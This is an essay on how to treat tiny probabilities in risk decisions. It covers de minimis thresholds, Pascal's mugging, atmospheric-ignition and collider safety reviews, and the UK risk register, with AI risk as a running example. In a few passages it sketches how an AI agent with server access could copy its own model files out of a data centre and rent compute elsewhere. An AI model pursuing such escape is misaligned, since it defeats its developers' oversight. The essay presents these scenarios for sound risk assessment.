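Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that criminals will use its model to shut down a hospital network. An analyst splits this into 100 equally likely scenarios with different attackers, hospitals and methods, so each has a probability of 1 in 10 million. If the company ignores anything below 1 in 1 million, it will dismiss all 100, even though it would have kept the risk on its list if the analyst had entered it as one scenario.

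In Martin Smith's example, one house in 10,000 in a certain area has asbestos in its walls. Half of the asbestos is blue and half is brown, and the two are equally harmful. If probabilities below 1 in 15,000 count as zero, a householder who lists "blue dust" and "brown dust" separately can drill into the wall, because each has a probability of only 1 in 20,000. A householder who lists them together as "asbestos dust" may have to stop. Ordinary expected value gives the same answer either way.

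One reply is that people should always use the most detailed description. But with enough detail every outcome, including the harmless ones, is improbable enough to ignore, which leaves no outcomes to include in the calculation. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If the top prize is $2m, the game is worth about $1m on average, yet each result has a probability below one in a million, so a player who ignored them all would see no reason to play. Another reply is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other outcome. Pruss's player would then have a reason to play, but this rule ignores nothing when all the outcomes are equally unlikely.

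Beckstead and Thomas describe a better fix, which they call tail discounting. The decision-maker ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, up to a fixed total probability. If the 100 hospital scenarios are the worst possible outcomes, a limit of one in a million removes ten of them and leaves 90. Splitting the scenarios further makes no difference. A company can get most of this benefit by estimating the probability of a whole category of harm before it dismisses any scenario within it.

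The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs pressed a related objection against Nicholas Smith in 2016. A wheel with 2 million slots illustrates the problem. On 200,000 of them the player wins a dollar, and on each of the other 1.8 million the player dies in a slightly different way. Each death has a probability of 1 in 2 million, so someone who ignores anything below one in a million will consider only the dollar and spin the wheel, despite a 90% chance of dying. Isaacs argued that Smith's rule must either permit such bargains, however high the risk and low the reward, or break the dominance principle. Under that principle, an option is better than another if it does at least as well whatever happens, and better in some cases. Smith can reply that his threshold varies with the decision, so a sensible person facing the wheel would set it lower. But to know how low, they must already have noticed that the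 small probabilities add up to 90%.

### Adding small risks together

Risks also add up across people. If ten million people each run a 1 in 2 million risk of death every year, on average five of them will die each year. Each person could reasonably ignore the risk, but a government responsible for all of them that did the same would be ignoring an average of five deaths a year.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the de minimis principle*, argue that a threshold will either lead people to ignore risks they shouldn't, even the certain death of a person, or be something ordinary people can't use. For example, a machine could kill exactly one person, chosen at random, in a country of ten million. Each person's risk would be only 1 in 10 million, so a threshold higher than that, applied to each person separately, would dismiss a certain death. An official can avoid this mistake by applying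 the threshold to the chance that anyone dies, but must then know about every risk to everyone and how the risks combine, which is the work the threshold was meant to save.

Regulators can reply that they have good reason to limit each person's risk, since a low total does not protect someone living next to the one dangerous plant. They can also reply that preventing five deaths might cost more than it is worth. Both replies are fair, but the second relies on comparing costs and benefits instead of on the threshold.

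Small risks also add up over time. Someone who ignores a 1 in 2 million chance of death will accept it for a dollar, then accept it again for another dollar. After about 1.4 million such bargains, the chance that they have died is one half. An AI company that releases many models to many users also takes its risks repeatedly, so a probability per conversation means little until it is multiplied by the number of conversations.

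### Exploiting someone who ignores small chances

A money pump is a series of choices in which people pay for something they could have had for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* examines whether such cases show that rational people must maximise expected utility. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) finds that one money pump is a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities.

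Suppose Anna ignores any chance below one in a million. There is a 1 in 100 chance that tomorrow a friend will offer her a choice between $50 and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning $10m. The ticket is worth $100 on average, so if the offer comes, Anna will take the ticket. But today her chance of winning the $10m is only 1 in 10 million, which she ignores, while choosing the cash would give her a 1 in 100 chance of $50. So today she wants to take the cash tomorrow, but she knows that she won't. She will therefore pay the friend 10 cents to leave the ticket out of the offer, even though she could get the same result for free by choosing the cash.

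Anna's preferences break the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, if she prefers the ticket to the cash, she should also prefer a 1 in 100 chance of the ticket to a 1 in 100 chance of the cash. She could avoid the money pump by making a plan and sticking to it, but then tomorrow she would have to turn down a ticket she considers worth twice as much as the cash. She could also ignore the loss of 10 cents, which is reasonable unless somebody can repeat the trick.

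A company is inconsistent in the same way if it dismisses a scenario because the first step is unlikely, but would want safeguards as soon as that step happened. Setting a tripwire to detect the first step takes little effort and deals with most of the problem.

Treating the small probability as zero in beliefs as well as in decisions creates further problems. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who did this would refuse every bet on the excluded possibility, even insurance for a penny. They also could not learn that they were wrong, because under the standard rule for revising beliefs no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Martin Smith therefore keeps the original probabilities in the model and ignores the small ones only when choosing, so that an outcome can be considered again if the evidence or the threshold changes. For a risk register,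 this means marking a scenario as dismissed and recording its estimated probability instead of deleting the entry.

### Timid, reckless or intransitive

A better-designed threshold would still have a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas show this with a story about a dying person whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, which seems a good trade. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket only 0.1% less likely to work. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 1 followed by 50,000 zeros years of life, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

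Every trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must accept at least one of three unwelcome features:

- **Timid** theories sometimes allow a person to turn down an increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of getting it.
- **Reckless** theories favour giving up any certain good, however great, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one.
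- **Intransitive** theories allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, for every slight drop in probability there is some larger prize that makes up for it. Enough slight drops bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. If the theory is also transitive, the final long shot must be better than the certain good at the start, which makes the theory reckless.

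Expected value with no ceiling on value is reckless, and Pascal's mugger exploits this. Beckstead and Thomas add that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any certain finite reward. Tail discounting and expected value with a ceiling are both timid, and timidity has odd results too. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Change it so that 99 in 100 wins save 10,000 lives and the other saves 999. Now repeat the change 999 times, each time multiplying the larger prize by ten and reducing the smaller one by one life. The final ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving a number of lives more than 1,000 digits long and otherwise saves nobody. Each change looks like a clear improvement, yet a timid theory can rank the last ticket no higher than the first. A ceiling on value also makes the importance of helping people here depend on how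 many happy lives exist in distant galaxies, because those lives may already have used up most of the available value.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) replies to Beckstead and Thomas that a formal theory is only a tool, which people can set aside when huge values break it. This reply is more defensible than it may seem. An organisation whose worst case is the death of everyone alive never has to weigh a value with 1,000 digits, so a timid theory has few drawbacks for it. People who count all possible future lives can't avoid the problem this way, and they have to decide how reckless they are willing to be.

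### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Martin Smith thinks probability thresholds fail because they measure the wrong thing. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a small risk of killing a pedestrian on the way. Almost nobody would get the painkillers by entering a stranger in a lottery where one ticket means death, even if there were so many tickets that the risk of a death was lower than on the drive. A probability threshold can't explain the difference, since the lottery is the smaller risk.

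Smith argues that a fatal crash on a short drive would be abnormal because something would have to go wrong, such as a brake failure or a driver losing consciousness. If the lottery produced the fatal ticket, nothing would have gone wrong, because some ticket had to come up and that one was as normal as any other. He calls risk measured this way normic, and proposes that people may ignore outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal given their evidence. Splitting the asbestos into blue and brown then makes no difference, because relabelling the dust doesn't make its release any more or less normal. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) combines the two measures, using abnormality to decide which outcomes are negligible while keeping probability in the framework.

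Smith's proposal fits the mugger case, since a stranger who commanded a nuclear arsenal would be very abnormal. It is less useful to a transport ministry, because each fatal crash is abnormal but some are practically certain across millions of journeys. A ministry that ignored the risk of each crash would again be ignoring small risks that add up to a large one. Smith can answer that people may ignore such risks but don't have to.

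Smith's test is hard to apply to AI because it is hard to know what would be normal. An engineer can say which part must fail before a bridge collapses. Developers don't understand language models in that way, so when a model does something dangerous, it may be unclear whether it malfunctioned or behaved as its training shaped it to. The test can still distinguish between some scenarios with the same estimated probability. One that requires five safeguards to fail independently on the same day is abnormal in Smith's sense, but one in which a system does what its training rewarded is not.

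### When a mere possibility deserves attention

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has worked since the 1990s on dangers for which nobody has a usable probability. He notes that almost any action might lead to disaster through some unforeseen chain of events. A new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to nuclear war, but so might a decision not to build it. Since there is no reason to think either chain more likely, the two possibilities cancel out, and planners can ignore both. Hansson's first test is therefore whether the opposite effect is equally possible. He adds three other signs that a possibility deserves attention: it is new, its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and it interferes with a complex system that might not recover, such as the climate.

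Readers of Yudkowsky's post applied much the same test to the mugger. One commenter observed that typing a random string of letters might cause mass death in another universe, but nobody stops typing, because not typing might cause it too. Likewise, the mugger might kill the people only if he gets the money. Another commenter answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the two possibilities don't cancel exactly, and with numbers that large even a tiny imbalance is enough to favor paying. The test therefore works against the mugger only for someone who has already limited how large the stakes can be. It is more useful for ordinary decisions, because a tiny imbalance multiplied by an ordinary loss comes to almost nothing.

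Hansson's tests are well suited to the AI scenario from the start of this account, in which a system copies itself out of a company's data centre. Suppose the company is deciding whether to give an AI agent access to the servers that hold its own model files.

An engineer can list the steps by which giving the agent access could lead to an escape: the agent reads the files, finds a way to send them out, and rents computers to run them on. Access could also make an escape less likely, for instance if the agent found and reported a security hole, but the company could get that benefit from an agent working on a copy of the server software with no model files on it. The possibilities are therefore not symmetrical and don't cancel out. The other signs point the same way. Companies have little experience of agents with this kind of access. A copy could run on any suitable computer for as long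 as someone paid the bill, so there is no obvious limit in space or time. And the copy would act on the internet, which banks, hospitals and power companies depend on.

The company can dismiss the claim that switching off an old AI model will anger some future superintelligent system, which will then punish humanity. It doesn't need to estimate the claim's probability, because keeping the old model running might anger the system just as much, and no mechanism makes one story more likely than the other.

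A scenario that passes Hansson's tests is worth estimating, though it may still be unlikely. After the estimate, the usual comparison of dismissing, monitoring and acting can begin. The tests are weaker for AI because nearly every scenario about advanced AI involves something new and a complex system, so the question about opposite effects mostly determines which scenarios pass.

### Paying one mugger attracts others

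*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) treats the mugging as a question of policy by continuing Bostrom's story. A friend warns Pascal that a gang is looking for people who maximise expected utility and place no upper limit on utility. Its members ask each victim how likely they are to keep a promise, then promise a reward large enough to make paying them worthwhile. Pascal is delighted and plans to accept, because every mugging leaves him better off in expectation. Allowing for his own errors in judging tiny probabilities changes how much the gang has to offer, but some offer is always large enough.

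A less committed victim would draw the opposite conclusion. If people can easily make money by claiming that a catastrophe is coming, they will do so whether or not it is real. Such a claim is then very weak evidence, and raising the number of threatened lives doesn't make it any stronger. Someone known for paying will also hear more of these claims, so the cost of paying the first mugger includes the money lost to later ones. Money spent on an unsupported claim also can't be spent on one that has evidence.

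This argument supports ignoring claims that come without a mechanism or evidence, not all claims with small probabilities. An astronomer who reports a 1 in 10,000 chance of an asteroid impact also publishes measurements that other observatories can check, so they would soon find out if the asteroid were invented. A funder can similarly ask people who warn about AI which steps lead to the harm, which of those steps anyone has demonstrated, and what result would show that the warning was wrong. A detailed story alone is not enough, since a language model can now write a plausible one in seconds.

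A drawback of the policy is that some real dangers will first be noticed by someone who has a hunch but no evidence. If a cheap test of the hunch exists, a funder can limit this drawback by paying for the test instead of the full safeguards, but the mugger never offers such a test.

### Is concern about AI catastrophe a Pascal's mugging?

Critics sometimes say that concern about AI catastrophe is a Pascal's mugging. In their view, advocates multiply a scenario's negligible probability by billions of lives, or by all future generations, and then demand money.

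The usual reply is that the probabilities are not negligible. The superforecasters gave human extinction from AI a 0.03% chance. They were far more sceptical than the experts, but even their figure is above Buffon's threshold, 300 times the regulators' one in a million, and three trillion times the probability that Pascal gave his mugger. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Pascal's mugging*, says that the name applies only when very high stakes are combined with very small probabilities, and that people sometimes misapply it to any case with high stakes. A critic may still think that 0.03% is far too high, but that is a disagreement about evidence, which a probability threshold cannot settle.

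A more careful version of the charge is about what one person can do. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the chance that a particular donation prevents it may be less than one in a million. The Forum entry compares this with voting, which many people think is worthwhile even though a single ballot hardly ever decides an election. Kosonen argues in her thesis, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most when choosing what to do. She also examines whether people should judge their efforts by what they achieve together, which would make the relevant probability much larger, but she finds problems with that approach too. The charge is weaker against governments and large AI companies, because their safeguards could remove a substantial share of the risk.

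It is fair to compare an advocate to the mugger if they answer doubts about the evidence by raising the number of lives at stake. The comparison is unfair if they instead offer a mechanism that others can test, and would lower their estimate if the test failed.

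## Atmospheric ignition and particle colliders: when experts say impossible

When a warning includes a mechanism, experts can try to refute it. Physicists have done so for two scenarios in which an experiment destroys the world. In the 1940s they studied whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and from 1999 whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. They concluded that neither disaster could happen, and they wrote down their reasons, so later readers can judge the reasoning.

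### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, when American scientists were planning the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that it could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. A bomb might make the air hot enough for some of them to fuse, the energy released might heat the air nearby, and the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon calculated that it would not.

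The best-known written argument is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It summarises the relevant calculations and dates from 1946, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. People now cite it as the reason the first nuclear test was safe, although the test took place the year before.

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated patch gains energy faster than it loses it, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates. The gains come from nitrogen nuclei that collide and fuse. Nobody had measured how often this happens, so the three physicists assumed that practically any two nuclei that touched would react, and that every reaction would release a lot of usable energy. The losses come from electrons in the hot air, which give off radiation that escapes because air is transparent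 to it.

The losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The report's "safety factor" is the ratio of losses to gains, and it falls as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin, so the three physicists also worked out what it would take to get the air that hot. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 m in radius, because the products of each reaction travel some distance before they give up their energy. This would require the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, whereas the first test bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The 1,500-tonne figure assumes that all the energy goes into the air, and the physicists expected at most 1% of the energy to do so.

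A hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous, since it loses less of its energy as radiation. But in a larger ball of hot air, the radiation would hit electrons on its way out and carry off more of their energy, which would stop the reaction.

The report could not exclude a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It called its argument complex and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis, and called for more work. It also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Bethe was cautious in public too. He told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken".

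A different figure became famous through an interview that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) writes that Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a number, and LA-602 does not give one. When Kent asked Bethe about the number in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

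Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he did say it and thought the risk just about acceptable. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The three-in-a-million figure shows what risk Compton was willing to take, but it isn't evidence about whether the atmosphere could ignite. Other physicists can repeat the comparison of gains and losses, but they can't check the probability because it came without a calculation.

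### The cosmic-ray argument

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashed gold nuclei together at very high energy. *The Black Hole Case*, a legal study of collider risks, recounts that in 1999 people worried the machine might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* that this was not credible, but he also mentioned strangelets. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) suggests that this remark may have started the wider alarm.

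A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks, particles that ordinary matter lacks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nearby nuclei, absorb them and grow. In the worst case it would turn the whole Earth into a ball about 200 m across.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions that would all have to hold. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, be able to form in a collision, and be negatively charged. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely. Strangelets are cold and a collision is extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. One generous model gives a single dangerous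 strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, while RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

Because the theory of strange matter is incomplete, the reviewers also looked for evidence in nature:

1. Cosmic rays are nuclei that fly through space, some of them with more energy than a collider can provide.
2. They have been hitting the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, for about five billion years. Iron nuclei have hit iron in its surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven machine.
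3. A strangelet made this way would be moving fast and would usually break up before it stopped. The reviewers assumed that one in a million would survive, which leaves the equivalent of 10²² dangerous tests.
4. The Moon still exists, so the chance of a disaster per collision is probably below about 1 in 10²².
5. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a limit of 2 in 100 billion, or 1 in 50 billion, over ten years.

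The third step is the weak one. In a collider two beams meet head-on, so the products may be almost at rest. If collisions made only strangelets of this kind, none made on the Moon would have survived, and the Moon's existence would not show that colliders are safe. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift into the gas that forms stars, and a star that contained one would eventually explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. But this limit would also fail if strangelets lasted long enough to be dangerous on Earth and still decayed before any star formed.

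The table shows how much the limits depend on the reviewers' assumptions. The last column multiplies each limit by 6 billion people, as Kent does.

| Evidence and assumption | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron, lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron, lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron hitting iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
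| Moon, gold hitting iron, RHIC's energy | No useful limit | – |
| Stars, Earth destroyed quickly | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Stars, Earth destroyed slowly | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

The lunar limit weakens as the natural collisions become more like RHIC's, and it disappears when the resemblance is closest. Jaffe and colleagues admitted that observation alone could not provide an entirely satisfactory limit. They did not think this mattered much, because they believed basic physics ruled out the danger anyway.

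### Kent's criticism

Kent criticizes physicists for describing weak upper bounds on the risk from RHIC as strong ones. He does not argue that RHIC was dangerous, and the true risk may be zero. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their bound of 2 in a billion per year adds up to 1 over that time, so it is compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth.

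The lunar limits are also stricter than the Moon's survival justifies. They allow for an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, and at that rate the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. For 95% confidence, the limits would need to be about three times higher.

After Kent objected, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and said they were not judging what risk was acceptable. But Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

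Nobody had decided beforehand how much risk would be acceptable. Kent argues that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so a limit that allows 120 expected deaths is not reassuring by itself. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. British radiation policy, however, aimed to keep the yearly chance that a nuclear waste site would seriously harm a small group of neighbours below one in a million. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives an acceptable risk of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, or 1 in 10²² if future generations count. Even the best lunar limit is about 2,000 times too weak to meet the looser standard.

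Defenders of the collider can say that the standard ignores the benefits of physics, which might one day save many lives. Kent accepts that this could justify a small risk, but notes that nobody had made that case to the public. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, proposed accepting any risk well below that of extinction by asteroid, which is about 1 in a billion a year. Kent replies that people's inability to avoid the asteroid risk doesn't justify adding a risk they could avoid.

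The figure of 1 in 10¹⁵ is debatable, but the case for setting a standard of acceptable risk before estimating the risk is hard to rebut. At RHIC, physicists with a stake in the experiment estimated the risk and then described it as small enough. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Brookhaven also had a reason to hurry, because a delay could have benefited its rival, CERN.

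### Arguments in layers

CERN commissioned its own review before it started the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and four of the five authors worked there. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth, which is equivalent to running the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times.

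By then most of the public concern was about microscopic black holes, and the difficulty was again that a collider's products can be slow. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might stay. Ellis and colleagues point out that theory predicts such a black hole would decay almost at once. If it did not decay, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, with no visible harm. If black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would take billions of years to do any damage, or those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers still see old stars of both kinds.

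The dense stars also help with an objection that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised in 2005 in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. The survival of distant stars is better evidence, because one could explode without killing anyone on Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the argument for the Earth by using the date at which it formed. They reasoned that if catastrophes were common, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours, and from this they calculated a risk from colliders of less than 1 in a trillion a year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the repair contains a fundamental error. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time is the same whenever it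 formed, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence of how common disasters are.

RHIC has since completed a 25-year programme, as Brookhaven National Laboratory noted in September 2026, and it did not destroy the Earth. That was the expected result, but it is only weak evidence against small risks. Even with a 1% chance of disaster every year, the Earth would have had a 78% chance of surviving that long.

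### What a flawed argument does to the odds

A limit such as 1 in 50 billion assumes that the reasoning behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it is not. Let D be the disaster and S the case in which the safety argument is sound:

P(D) = P(D if S) × P(S) + P(D if not S) × P(not S)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The case where the argument is sound adds about 1 in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is about a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the argument had concluded that disaster was impossible,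 the total would still be 1 in 10 million.

The correction matters only when the stated risk is tiny. If an argument gives a 10% chance of disaster, the same allowance for error barely changes the estimate, and a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Anyone who uses a de minimis threshold should therefore compare it with the corrected total.

Serious flaws in scientific papers are common enough to matter. In 2007 Cokol and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 2004 García-Berthou and Alcaraz found that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal were wrong, mostly because of rounding or copying mistakes. Ord and colleagues count about 30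 steps in Dar's argument about exploding stars. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to limit. Kent's own paper mistakenly doubled one of the limits it criticised. The error stood until 2015, though it did not affect the conclusions.

Most mistakes are like that one, so these error rates probably overstate the chance that a safety argument fails completely. The rates also come largely from medicine, and few medical papers get as much attention as a claim that the world will not end. The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. An arithmetic error in the RHIC review would not make strangelets exist, and Ord and colleagues admit they have very little idea what this chance is for the LHC. Their formula therefore can't establish whether the collider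 was safe, but it shows that a figure like 1 in 10⁴⁰ reflects the argument much more than the actual risk. An LHC reviewer mentioned that figure in a talk quoted in a legal analysis, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

Several independent arguments that a disaster is impossible are more reliable than one. If three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion. But related arguments can share mistakes. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error that would invalidate all three, the chance that they all fail is also about 1 in 100,000, and adding a fourth argument with the same weakness would not help.

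### Two verdicts that were wrong

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Physicists then split atoms by firing particles at them, and so few hit a nucleus that the process used much more energy than it released. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round this. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, the reaction would keep itself going. Physicists discovered in late 1938 that uranium nuclei could split, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor four years later. Rutherford had been right about the method he knew, but his conclusion covered methods that nobody had yet thought of.

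The other verdict was Los Alamos's calculation of the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected an explosion equal to between 4 and 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing. Instead, it broke up in the explosion and produced extra fuel for fusion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

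Castle Bravo is an uncomfortable comparison for LA-602, because both came from the same laboratory and dealt with reactions between light nuclei. The bomb was at least 1.9 times as powerful as predicted, while LA-602's lowest safety factor for the atmosphere was 1.6. But Bravo's designers were making a best estimate, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger, and their lowest safety factor applied to a temperature that no bomb could produce. Exaggerating the danger protects against using a wrong value for a reaction in the calculation, but not against leaving a reaction out, which was the mistake with Castle Bravo.

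People remember these two cases because the experts were wrong. Nobody keeps a list of inventions, such as perpetual motion machines, that experts correctly called impossible, so famous reversals can't show how often such verdicts fail. If experts had made 10,000 such verdicts and only these two were wrong, the failure rate would be 1 in 5,000. That would be a good reason to trust an expert who says something is impossible, but it would not justify putting the odds that the expert is wrong at 1 in a billion.

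### What a written dismissal should contain

A written dismissal should describe the mechanism it rules out step by step and identify which step fails and why. LA-602 does this well by showing that the fire dies because radiation removes energy faster than fusion supplies it. The description also shows what the dismissal doesn't cover. Rutherford's argument ruled out getting power by firing particles at atoms, and it would have been sound if he had claimed only that.

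A safety assessment should also give more than one argument and say what the arguments have in common. Someone who didn't write it should then try to find flaws in it. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommended a devil's advocate to do this, and Ord and colleagues suggest two teams that criticise each other in several rounds. The critics should not depend on the project for their jobs or research.

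Finally, anyone who dismisses a risk should name the findings that would reopen the question. Ellis and colleagues came close to doing this when they planned to use the first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions at the LHC to test the model of a collision as a furnace, on which part of their safety argument rested. For the test to trigger a response, CERN would also have had to commit in advance to an action, such as stopping the beams, if the results did not fit the model.

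AI companies can meet all of these requirements, but they can rarely base a dismissal on physical law. For example, if an AI model's files take up 1 terabyte and the data centre's connection carries at most 1 megabit per second, the system would need about three months to copy itself out. That limit holds only while the connection stays slow, there is no other way out, and nobody finds a way to shrink the files. Engineers can change any of these conditions, and an AI system with enough access might too. Physical law also can't rule out scenarios that depend on whether people will believe a lie or whether a criminal will give up.

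AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays. The collider argument is persuasive because cosmic rays have already caused many similar collisions at higher energies without destroying the world. Earlier AI models have not destroyed the world either, but the next one will be more capable, so their record does not show that it will be safe.

An expert who calls an AI takeover impossible therefore usually relies on a less secure argument than the collider physicists had. If such an argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the scenario has a 1% chance of happening if the argument is wrong, the risk is at least 1 in 1,000. With the $1,000bn loss from the earlier example, that risk is too high to dismiss if monitoring would give a timely warning.

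## The UK National Risk Register: which scenarios a government leaves out

A government has to compare risks such as floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and power cuts, and tell hospitals, councils and police forces which of them to plan for. The British government makes this comparison in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2008 it has also published an unclassified version, the National Risk Register.

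The July 2026 edition of the National Risk Register does not include AI among its 95 risks. The government still tracks AI in other documents, so it hasn't dismissed the subject, but those documents impose fewer requirements. AI's placement there has a lot to do with how officials compile the register.

### How a risk gets its score

Officials begin by asking departments, scientists and outside experts what could go wrong. Each risk they agree on has an owner, the department that deals with the subject in normal times. The owner describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of the risk that planners still think plausible enough to prepare for, and estimates its likelihood and impact. Independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts then challenge the estimates, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) by the Cabinet Office, the department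 that coordinates the others.

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. That period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for attacks, because malicious threats can change much faster. Owners estimate the likelihood of a flood from data and models. For an attack, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then turn the result into a percentage.

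Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Owners score each kind, and the scores combine into one number from 1 to 5. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) provides the likelihood bands below, and the government's *National Risk Register* (2025) provides the examples of harm.

| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
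|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

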